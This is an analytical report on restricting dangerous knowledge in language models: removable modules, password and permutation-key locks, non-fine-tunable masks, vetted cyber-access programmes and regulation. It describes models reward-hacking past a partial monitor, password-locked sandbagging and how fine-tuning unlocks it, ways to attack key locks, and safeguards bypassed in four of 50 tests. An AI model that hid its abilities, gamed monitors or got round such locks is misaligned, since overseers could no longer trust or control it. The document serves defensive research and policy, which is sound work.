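Roland and colleagues tested models that had learned only to predict text. Commercial models also go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, refuse some requests and solve problems. The researchers don't know whether post-training would strengthen or erode the separation. One reason for concern is that Morrison and colleagues had to let the shared weights change when they turned separately trained experts into a chatbot. If the example conversations used in post-training include good answers about viruses,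 the shared weights could learn virology from them.

Two results are more hopeful. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to chat and to refuse medical questions, and these models learned to refuse better than an unfiltered model did. So a model doesn't need detailed knowledge of a subject to recognise that it should decline. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing during post-training to stop models from cheating on tasks. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with a monitor that could recognise only one of three ways to cheat. When they penalised that method, the model learned to use another in about 26% of attempts. Routing the detected cheating to a removable module, then deleting the module, reduced every kind of cheating to almost zero. A related method also worked when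 they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model.

Ward and colleagues show that routing can work in post-training and in models larger than GRAM's. But they added their modules at the start of post-training to contain a new behaviour, so their result doesn't show whether knowledge separated in the main training stays separated through post-training. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this by giving the existing 5-billion-parameter GRAM model ordinary chat training, removing a module, and repeating the relearning test.

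No one has tested GRAM at the scale of a frontier model. Its largest version has less than a twentieth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and isn't a mixture of experts. Small engineering choices can also have large effects. In a 200-million-parameter model, mixing gradients from different kinds of text before each update cut the compute ratio on the subjects kept from 1.11 to 0.75. Roland and colleagues warn that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may not want. Anthropic has not applied it to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

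## One public set of weights with a secret key

A developer who publishes a GRAM model without its virology module still has to deliver that module, a large file of weights, to every approved laboratory. Some researchers have instead tried to publish all the weights, including those that hold restricted knowledge, and withhold only a short secret key that activates that knowledge. They mainly want to prevent misuse, though the same method could protect private or licensed data. It is easy to make the public model work without the key, but hard to stop people from getting at the restricted knowledge in the file.

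### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest secret is a password that the user types along with a question. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to work this way, though they wanted to test whether safety evaluators could find hidden abilities, not to control access. They fine-tuned each model to give its best answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding test, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote good programs with the password, but without it wrote programs like those of a one-billion-parameter model.

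They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model little. Fine-tuning on one subject also recovered ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

As with unlearning, the model probably still has the ability, hidden by a simple rule that a little training can change. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a lock would be harder to remove if it were part of the model from the start. They trained small models from scratch on a toy task of applying a series of functions to four digits. These models could still be unlocked, though it took two to four times as much data as for models locked by fine-tuning.

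An attacker with no good examples can have the model generate many answers, score them, and train it on the best. This recovered most of the coding ability. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak mathematician that it rarely produced a correct answer to train on.

Larger models are no harder to unlock. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tried to disguise the locks. One correct example of a locked task restored full performance on it, while examples of tasks that were not locked did not help. An attacker therefore needs at least one good answer to the kind of question they want to ask, and in virology they could probably find one in a published paper.

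In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the password as a real form of access control. Their key is ten random tokens, which an approved user puts in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They trained models on medical questions, each paired with a detailed answer and a refusal. The models learned to prefer the detailed answer when the key was present and the refusal when it was absent. A version based on Llama-3-8B chose correctly between answering and refusing on 99.8% of test questions. Its medical answers scored 92.5 with the key, compared with 81.2 for the original model, and its general ability hardly changed.

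Liu and colleagues tested the lock with ten random keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. This is weak evidence, because Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token keys and nobody would attack the lock by guessing. Liu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which Greenblatt and colleagues used to open their own lock. Some attackers may not need fine-tuning, because *Locket* (2025) reports that adversarial prompts bypass password locks more often than its own locks, which use separately trained weights. SudoLM could still be useful on a hosted model, whose owner controls fine-tuning and can watch for suspicious prompts.

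### Moving the key into the weights

El Feghali and colleagues designed Tiered Language Models to avoid this weakness. The key is a list of pairs of positions in the network. An approved user swaps the weights in each pair to get a more capable model.

A toy network with two layers of two neurons shows how this works. Each layer takes in a number and adds its neurons' outputs to it. In layer 1, neuron A outputs a copy of the number it receives, and neuron B always outputs 1. In layer 2, neuron C always outputs −1, and neuron D outputs the amount by which the number exceeds 3, or zero if it doesn't. The key says to swap A and D. If the input is 2, the results are:

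| Arrangement | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public (A and B, then C and D) | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 |
| Keyed (D and B, then C and A) | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 + 3 = 5 |

Since reordering neurons within a layer changes nothing, the key swaps them between layers. Applying the key a second time restores the public model.

In the 180-million-parameter version, the key swaps 878 pairs of neurons and two pairs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. The swapped neurons and heads contain about 5% of the model's weights.

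When El Feghali and colleagues shuffled 5% of the weights of an ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, its score on the MMLU exam fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A developer therefore can't add the lock to a finished model and has to train both arrangements from the start.

### Training two models in one file

The first stage, joint pretraining, uses only public text. The training program runs each batch through both arrangements and calculates a weight update for each. It applies the keyed arrangement's update to the keyed weights and the average of the two updates to all the others. For example, if the update would raise a weight by 0.4 under the public arrangement and lower it by 0.2 under the keyed one, an ordinary weight goes up by 0.1 and a keyed weight goes down by 0.2.

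The public model's training does not control the keyed 5% of the weights, so the model learns to rely on the other 95%. This matters in the second stage, when the keyed weights change again.

In that stage, private fine-tuning, the developer freezes the 95% and trains the keyed weights on restricted data, using the keyed arrangement. But those weights are also in the public model, in different positions, and changing them could damage it or let it learn something. The developer limits this with a penalty:

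total loss = (keyed model's loss on private text) + 0.1 × KL(*p*, *q*)

Here *p* is the public model's prediction of the next token before private fine-tuning and *q* is its prediction now. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between them:

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

If the public model used to give two words a 50% chance each and still does, the penalty is zero. If it now gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. A heavier penalty keeps the public model's predictions closer to the original but limits how much the keyed model can learn.

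Running every batch through both arrangements doubles the computing needed for pretraining. El Feghali and colleagues found that running the keyed arrangement on only one batch in twenty added 5% more computing and produced a keyed model that was nearly as good. Their 180-million-parameter model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary one to predict public text equally well. Together, these would increase the computing needed to pretrain a tiered model by about 11%, which is a modest increase if the lock works.

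### Spanish, instructions and invented people

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text. These models are too small to have dangerous knowledge, so the researchers tested the method on three harmless substitutes for it.

The larger model was trained on four billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed model got steadily better at predicting Spanish and no worse at English. The public model did not improve at Spanish, and its English stayed the same. Training on Portuguese gave a very similar result.

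They also taught the 650-million-parameter model to follow instructions. Another language model judged the answers, and the keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 training steps, while the public model's fell to about 15%. The two rates total roughly 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the two models' answers with each other. If so, the public model lost more often because its opponent had improved, and the keyed model only had to beat a model that had never learned to follow instructions.

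The third test used 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary such as $83,472. The 180-million-parameter model learned every fact in its keyed arrangement and recalled none in its public arrangement. This is the clearest result, because a model has almost no chance of guessing such a salary.

The method can also support several levels of access. El Feghali and colleagues built a model with three keys. The first unlocks German, the second unlocks German and Turkish, and the third adds Spanish. The public model's loss on English changed by less than 0.005 while they added the three languages.

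### A very small key

A LoRA adapter learned Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement did, with 1% as many weights as the model has. A key is far smaller than the adapter because it contains positions and no learned numbers.

| Model size | Adapter | Key |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB |
| 1 billion | 16 MiB | 16.70 KiB |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB |

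The key sizes assume the most compact encoding possible, which El Feghali and colleagues calculated but did not build. They also did not train the two largest models in the table.

A small key may not be an advantage. A two-gigabyte file is easy to send to an approved laboratory, and anyone running a 100-billion-parameter model must download a much larger file anyway. A small key is also easier to leak, since an employee could paste it into an email.

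The better argument for the key is that researchers can download and study every weight. But without the key, they would not know which arrangement of the weights produces the restricted behaviour, so they couldn't study that behaviour directly.

### Three attacks on the lock

El Feghali and colleagues tested the lock against three attackers who have all the public weights. In the first test, the attacker also has 200 of the 400 biographies and fine-tunes the public model on them. The model quickly memorised those 200 but recalled nothing about the other 200, even after 100 passes over the data. A model with no earlier training on any of the biographies gave the same result. The public weights contained the facts about the other 200, but this fine-tuning did not recover them.

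El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with password-locked models, which can be unlocked with very little training. The two tests are hard to compare because training a locked model on solved mathematics problems gets it to try to solve others too, while training on one invented person's salary doesn't help a model produce another's. A fairer comparison would put a password on the same 400 biographies and run the same attack.

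In the second test, the attacker knows part of the key. El Feghali and colleagues applied 100 random subsets of the correct swaps for each fraction of the key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply.

This is a good sign, but the attacker in this test could not train the model. Someone with 85% of the swaps could apply them and fine-tune the result, as the thieves of scrambled models did to repair their last errors. The test also measured only correct recall of the biographies, which could hide gradual progress. The keyed arrangement is a competent model of English, so an attacker without any private data can judge a set of swaps by how well the resulting model predicts English. If a single correct swap gives even slightly better predictions than a wrong one, the attacker could find the key a few pairs at a time.

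In the third test, the attacker looks for the keyed weights by their size. Private fine-tuning tends to leave keyed neurons with smaller weights than their neighbours. A simple program that picked the ones with the smallest weights had an F1 score of about 54%. Because the program already knew how many units to pick, this score equals the share of its picks that were correct. Random picks would be correct about 5% of the time.

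Knowing which neurons belong to the key does not reveal how to pair them. For the 1,756 keyed neurons in the smaller model, the number of possible pairings has more than 2,000 digits. That rules out guessing the full pairing, but not necessarily a search that can test pairs separately. There are only about 1.5 million possible pairs, and a computer could try each of them on a short text. El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches of this kind among the attacks they have not tried.

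A developer could also reveal the keyed positions by publishing an update. Private fine-tuning changes only the keyed weights, so anyone with both versions could compare them and see which weights had changed. To avoid this, the developer would have to publish only the final version or change the other weights as well.

### Stored facts and general skills

The biography test concerns facts that an attacker can't get elsewhere. But an attacker who wants a general skill can ignore the hidden version and teach the public model the skill again. El Feghali and colleagues did not train the public arrangement on Spanish, which would have tested this.

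In another experiment, they fine-tuned an ordinary 180-million-parameter model on two billion tokens of Spanish, updating the same share of its weights, and it became about as good at Spanish as the keyed model. The keyed model's own Spanish training took about two and a half hours on eight H100 processors. Spanish text is free, and an attacker who trained the public model on the same text would probably get a similar result at a similar cost.

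For a general skill, the lock can do little better than filtering the subject out of the training data, which attackers with enough data can reverse. It could do worse if the hidden Spanish helps the public model learn the language faster. Training a tiered model and an ordinary one on increasing amounts of Spanish would show whether it does. Outsiders could run this experiment because the research group has released models of eight sizes. The model card for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M* includes the key, since that model was trained only on public text and contains nothing that needs protecting.

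The lock therefore seems better suited to a company's private records than to virology knowledge. But a company that uses it publishes those records in scrambled form, so a hospital using it could hardly tell patients that their data had stayed on the premises.

### If the key gets out

El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof that the key is hard to find. That matters because TaylorMLP's designers also thought that recovering their hidden weights was infeasible, until an attack did it for a few cents. Tiered models have so far withstood only three attacks, all devised by their own designers.

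A failure would also be permanent. Everyone who has downloaded the file already has the restricted knowledge and needs only the key to use it. The developer can't issue a new key for the same weights, because the arrangement has been part of the model since the start of pretraining. Training a new model with a new key wouldn't help, because the old key would still open the old files. Approved users at the same level share one key, so the developer can't cut off just one of them, and the risk of a leak grows with every user.

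A withheld module is safer in this respect because it is not in the public file, so no future attack on that file can extract it. With a tiered model, attackers can keep a copy for years and try each new method of unlocking it as it appears. For knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen, the convenience of a single file does not seem to justify that risk.

### Withholding a map of the trained weights

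A secret can instead protect a model against being changed. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Private Mask Pre-Training, a method in which the developer releases a complete model that is meant to be less useful to fine-tune. The goal is to stop other companies from profiting by adapting a developer's model, and to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes.

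The developer starts with a short trial run to find which weights training pushes most strongly to change. It selects the top 70% and records them in a mask, a list with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for each of the others. The main training updates only the selected weights. The other 30% keep their random starting values but are still used in every calculation. The developer then publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret.

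A user without the mask can't tell the trained weights from the random, untrained ones, so ordinary fine-tuning changes both. Wang and colleagues argue that the trained weights have adapted to the random ones around them, and that changing the random ones disrupts this adaptation. A customer with the mask can fine-tune only the trained weights.

Wang and colleagues' mathematical argument is weaker than it looks. They assume that the model's original loss curves upward when the untrained weights move, and conclude that a small fine-tuning step of size η raises that loss on average by at least *c*η², for some positive number *c*. But training never brought the untrained weights to their best values, so moving them also changes the loss by an amount proportional to η. When η is small, this change is much larger than the η² term, and it can lower the loss. They acknowledge in their proof sketch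 that the sign of this change is not guaranteed. The argument also concerns the original loss, while someone who fine-tunes a model mostly cares about the new task.

They tested the method on GPT-2 and on a model with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama design, using GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table gives percentage scores for the TinyLlama models when the user fine-tunes all the weights without the mask.

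| Test | Masked model before | Masked model after | Ordinary model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews | 50.8 | 76.0 | 83.1 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 50.7 | 63.8 | 79.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 38.7 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| Logical inference (matched topics) | 32.8 | 59.5 | 71.2 |
| Average of all nine scores | 42.2 | 59.6 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning improved the ordinary model by about 30 points on average and the masked model by about 17. Changing the learning rate or training for longer did not close the gap. But the masked model is still far from "non-fine-tunable", because a user who wants to sort film reviews would get a useful improvement.

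Wang and colleagues also report that the mask does not harm the model before fine-tuning, but their tests can't show this because neither model could do the tasks yet. On film reviews, for example, both scored about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Both had been trained on only about 164 million tokens, whereas El Feghali and colleagues trained a model one-sixth the size on 18 billion. Models with so little training have little ability for the mask to damage, and the mask's effect on fine-tuning might also be quite different in a fully trained model.

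The mask may be easy to find as well. Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who looks at the gradients of the published model, and found too much overlap between trained and untrained weights to separate them reliably. They did not consider an attacker who reconstructs the random starting weights. Software generates these from a number called a seed, and researchers often choose a simple one, such as the 42 that Wang and colleagues used. An attacker who guessed the seed and knew the software could regenerate the starting weights and compare them with the published file. Any weight that had not changed would be outside the mask. A developer could prevent this by choosing a long random seed and keeping it secret.

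In *Secret Coordinates*, Choi proves a very limited result about a related scheme, in which the developer rewrites the weights with a secret rotation that leaves the model's answers unchanged. In a simple two-layer linear model with *d* hidden features, someone who tries to rescale features one by one without knowing the rotation achieves on average only 2/(*d* + 2) of the intended change, or less than 0.1% with 2,880 features. But the rotation doesn't protect against full fine-tuning or an ordinary LoRA adapter of sufficient rank, which are the methods most people would use.

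## Deciding who may use the restricted part

A developer that gives only some people access to a dangerous ability has to choose who gets it. The best working examples involve models that nobody can download. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give vetted security workers more help with hacking than the public gets. The aim is to prevent misuse without hampering defenders. This is difficult because a team testing its own company's software may ask a model the same questions as a criminal planning to break into it.

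### One model under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for security work and the life sciences.

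Fable's weights are complete. Its cybersecurity safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that check what passes between the user and the model and block anything in a forbidden category. Approval loosens these blocks for a customer only in that customer's field, so a company approved for security work is still subject to the biology blocks.

The security programme also covers Claude Opus 5.5, a model open to the public, so the safeguards for approved users can be compared directly with the public ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reports that Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. The public safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for the lowest tier of approved users stopped 46 at some point, and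 the other four succeeded.

Only the safeguards differed, so anyone who gets past them can use the model's full abilities. The four successes are a little worrying because this kind of work seems to go beyond what the lowest tier allows. But a user who failed 46 times and succeeded four times would leave a conspicuous record.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and is a partial exception. SecurityBrief US reported in April that its highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work with fewer restrictions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it was technically a separate model, but OpenAI kept it on its own servers. The ordinary GPT-5.4 probably had most of the same knowledge, so the fine-tuning seems mainly to have loosened a safeguard rather than added a missing part.

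### Who gets in

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Penetration testing, the main activity in the upper two tiers, means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing programs that exploit flaws | The same for critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
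| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence of competence, such as an accreditation or public credit for reporting a recent vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

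Some requirements depend on the applicant's word. Organisations attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, though Anthropic's software enforces a few others, such as the expiry of access keys. The checks also establish an applicant's identity much more reliably than their intentions. They probably work against dishonest applicants mainly by deterring them, since people are less likely to plan a crime on an account linked to their passport.

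OpenAI asks for a government identity document, basic facts about the business and a description of the intended use. Customers may not share their credentials and must report any suspected misuse immediately. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover the resulting third-party claims, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. That gives a company a strong reason to watch its own staff. OpenAI says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

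Anthropic's rules limit the number of users in each organisation but do not give the number of organisations admitted. OpenAI announced in April that it was expanding access from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, which is a plan and not a count of members. Actual figures from both companies would be useful because the risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access.

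Both companies want to see what approved users do. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff can review exchanges that automated systems flag. Outlook Respawn reported that when Anthropic released an earlier model, Fable 5, it set a 30-day retention period for inputs and outputs of Mythos-class models. In *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), the French trade publication LeMagIT describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for access without the filters.

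The surveillance has gaps. Thirty-day retention is too short if an attack comes to light three months later and nothing was flagged at the time. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme with no data retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may restrict its most permissive models where it has less visibility. The restrictions could apply to customers who want no data retained, particularly those who reach the models through another company's platform.

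### Matching credentials to knowledge

These programmes approve people for broad kinds of work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a finer-grained system that matches each user's credentials to particular categories of knowledge.

In virology, for example, a model should refuse to explain how to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system. But an attacker can break that request into ordinary questions, such as which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask the same question. A filter that checks only the text must allow both requests or block both, and the attacker can easily invent a reassuring reason for asking.

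In Wybitul's system, experts would divide a field into small pieces of knowledge, judge how often each piece serves harmful purposes, and attach a credential to each level of risk. Basic biology would be open to everyone. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user. Details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. When the model began to produce an answer in a restricted category, the system would look up the user's credentials and let the model continue or tell the user which credential was missing. If the category was unclear, the system could let the model answer and log the exchange for review.

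If a developer required verification only for questions its model now refuses, honest users could only gain, because they could verify themselves and get an answer. Stopping attackers who ask ordinary-looking questions would burden honest users more, because the developer would have to restrict some answers that are now open. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. By comparison, one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5%.

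That average is a poor guide to the effect on the people most affected, because a microbiologist might face the check in most conversations while nearly everyone else would never see it. The certificate is also an imperfect test. It shows that someone knows how to handle a pathogen safely, but a malicious scientist would know that too. Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may not divide neatly into restricted and unrestricted parts, because every piece of it may be essential to harmless work.

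### A filter, a module or a file

Wybitul considers three ways for a developer to enforce the categories on its own servers. A separate model for each set of permissions would be secure, but the developer would have to maintain dozens of models. A classifier outside the model is the most practical option, but it often has to be less capable than the model it checks to avoid slowing answers, and attackers can exploit that difference. The third option is to store each category in its own module and check the user's permission when the model switches the module on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose access to its knowledge. Wybitul had not tested this. GRAM, which came later, also stores each category in its own module, but the developer switches the modules on and off instead of the model.

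A developer could instead send approved users the module as a file, or give them a secret key that unlocks weights they already have. Either way, the developer loses most of the control that a server provides.

| | Filter on a hosted model | Module switched on at the server | File or key handed to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes, if it keeps logs | Yes, if it keeps logs | No |
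| Can it withdraw access? | Yes, at once | Yes, at once | Only by contract, since the user keeps the copy |
| Can it trace a leak? | To an account | To an account | Only if every copy carries a different mark |
| What does an unapproved user get by defeating the model's refusals? | The restricted ability | A model without the module | The public model, which may still contain the ability if only a key is missing |

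The module is safer than the filter against clever prompts, but the filter is much easier to adjust. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% after release because they were stopping too much harmless work, but kept the blocks on dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. A developer that found a similar mistake in a module would have to retrain the model or open the whole module to more people. The two methods work well together, with the module for the most dangerous knowledge and a filter for cases where the boundary is still uncertain.

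Hosting also lets a developer withdraw a model from everyone. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that earlier Fable and Mythos models went offline because of government directives, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says that access to Fable 5 later returned. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw a single customer's access if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. If the customer had the weights as a file, either company could demand that the customer delete it but couldn't ensure that this happened.

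Some laboratories will still want the file, for example because they can't send unpublished research to an outside server. The developer could give them an encrypted copy of the module to run on a confidential GPU, which decrypts weights only in protected memory. If the GPU had to request the decryption key each time it started, the developer could end access by refusing the next request. The developer could also require the machine to keep a log. These measures would restore a good deal of control, provided the hardware was secure.

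ByteDance, which vetted voice clips for MegaTTS3 instead of users, had no individual access to monitor or withdraw.

### A thousand holders

Suppose a developer sends a virology module to 1,000 approved laboratories, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it. The chance that a particular laboratory does not leak is 0.999. If the laboratories are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

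1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 1,000 laboratories, the chance of at least one leak over three years is about 95%. With 100 laboratories, the yearly chance would be about 10%. To bring the yearly chance down to 1% with all 1,000, each laboratory would have to reduce its yearly chance of a leak to one in 100,000.

The 0.1% figure is only an assumption, and leaks at real laboratories are not independent. If many laboratories used the same cloud provider, one breach could expose several copies at once. For the same average risk, leaks would then occur in fewer years, but one leak would still be enough to defeat the restriction. The risk also depends on whether organisations or individual people count as holders. If forty organisations each filled the 25 places in Anthropic's most restricted tier, 1,000 people would have access.

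A hosted programme has the same problem with stolen credentials, but each theft does less damage. Anthropic's Defense Access currently requires access keys to expire within seven days, and it will stop allowing them on 15 December 2026. Someone who steals a key today can use the model for at most a week and never obtains the weights, whereas someone who steals a module can use it forever and pass it on.

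To trace leaks from laboratories, the developer could mark each copy with a different pattern of changes to the weights, too small to affect the model's answers. If a module then appeared online, the pattern would identify the laboratory it came from, and the developer could refuse to send that laboratory anything else.

Marking mainly discourages deliberate leaks. It does little to stop an outside thief, who may not care which laboratory gets blamed, and it doesn't recall a leaked copy. Suppose half of the 0.1% risk comes from insiders acting deliberately, and marking deters four-fifths of them. The risk per laboratory then falls to 0.06%, and the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from 63% to 45%. The reduction is worthwhile, but 45% is still far too high for knowledge that could help someone cause a pandemic.

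A careful leaker may also be able to remove the mark. Two laboratories that compared their copies would find where they differed, and further fine-tuning might blur the pattern. Permutation keys are harder to mark, because all the users at one level share the same key. The developer might be able to leave a few different swaps out of each user's key, which would reduce performance somewhat, but two users could then combine their keys to recover the complete one.

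The arithmetic is a reason to have few holders, or to keep the module on a server. But a small programme is more likely to exclude people with a good reason to use the module.

### Who gets left out

Large companies can meet most of Anthropic's requirements fairly easily, because they already have security certificates, managed devices and staff to fill in the forms. Independent researchers have a harder time. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described running into Anthropic's new blocks in April, when Mythos was going only to organisations the company had selected. Helton pointed out that AI agents greatly speed up the work of testers who simulate attacks. Real attackers benefit too, so blocking honest testers is unfair and also harms security.

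Anthropic has since partly addressed this complaint. An individual can now get Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. But Red Team Access remains closed to individuals, including those who report flaws for rewards. Anthropic's caution is understandable, since an individual has no employer to supervise them or lose business if they misbehave. Still, a researcher with a long public record of responsible reports may be less risky than a new employee of an approved firm. Letting such researchers qualify, perhaps with closer monitoring, would be fairer and probably no more dangerous.

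The same difficulty arises between countries. Before October 2026, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some verified US organisations, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access among the reasons for refusing it. That risk is real where a government can order a company to share its tools, but refusing on these grounds may leave a hospital there without the best defences because of laws it did not choose. Wybitul's system has a similar weakness, because the certificates it relies on do not exist everywhere. Where they are unavailable, Wybitul suggests approving applicants by hand until local authorities can provide an equivalent.

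OpenAI has responded partly by committing $1 billion, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. It also offered Ukraine's government access in September 2026 to help defend civilian infrastructure. Subsidies help only organisations that qualify but cannot afford the service, and offers to particular governments still leave OpenAI deciding which countries deserve help.

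Developers have a lot of freedom in deciding who gets access. OpenAI can end a customer's access at its sole discretion. Anthropic tells rejected applicants they may apply again after seven days, but its rules don't provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic also decides which security firms may sell services that use the less restricted models, which could greatly affect their business.

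*Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders* summarises OpenAI's view that objective identity checks avoid arbitrary choices. This is reasonable for the lowest tiers, where the main question is whether an applicant is a real person. It is less convincing for higher tiers, where someone has to judge whether a firm needs to attack power grids for its work. An independent body could make those judgements, or hear appeals against them, and publish how many applicants from each country it accepted. The US government's involvement in Anthropic's top tier provides an outside check, but applicants from other countries may not consider it neutral.

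### Auditors

Safety auditors need access that none of these tiers provides. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers may miss serious problems. With the weights, an auditor can search for dangerous inputs more efficiently, study the model's internal workings, and fine-tune it to see what it could be made to do. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the developer built the model, including its data and internal test results.

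Later work on password-locked models supports them, because fine-tuning brought out abilities that ordinary prompting missed. An auditor with access to Mythos would face fewer blocks than a member of the public, but that access alone would not let the auditor fine-tune the weights.

Auditors of a partly released model need access to the withheld part too. Anyone can download the public part of a GRAM-style model and try to teach it virology, but to judge the result they need to know how well the complete model does at virology. They would also want the labels used to decide which papers the module was trained on, since the public part may have learned virology from papers the classifier missed.

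The risk of a leak is a weak reason to refuse access to a small number of auditors. At the rate assumed above, ten auditors with their own copies would add about a 1% chance of a leak per year. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards that would reduce this risk further. For example, an auditor could work at a secure site on the developer's own machines, with permission to fine-tune the weights but no way to copy them.

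The developer would then be able to watch the auditor's work, which protects the weights but threatens the auditor's independence. If the auditor's access depended on terms like those for OpenAI's security customers, the developer could end it as soon as the results became embarrassing. The auditor therefore needs a contract that guarantees both access until the audit is finished and the right to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

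## How laws and definitions of openness treat a partly released model

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It confines specialist knowledge of hacking to a removable module and publishes everything else under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The module stays on the company's servers, where vetted security firms pay to use the complete model. European law and the main American proposals are mostly written as if a developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't, so applying them to this company takes some interpretation.

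Many of the rules depend on how much computing went into training. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the market to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 waives the two documentation requirements for a model under a free and open-source licence if its "parameters, including the weights" are public, along with information on its architecture and use.

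The waiver does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The company's model exceeds that threshold by a fifth, so it does not qualify for the waiver, however much of it the company publishes. The company must also test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It could try to persuade the European Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but the duties would apply until the Commission agreed.

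A model trained with a tenth as much computing could qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). They set the lower limit for a general-purpose model at 10²³ operations, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), and the model must be able to generate language, images or video.

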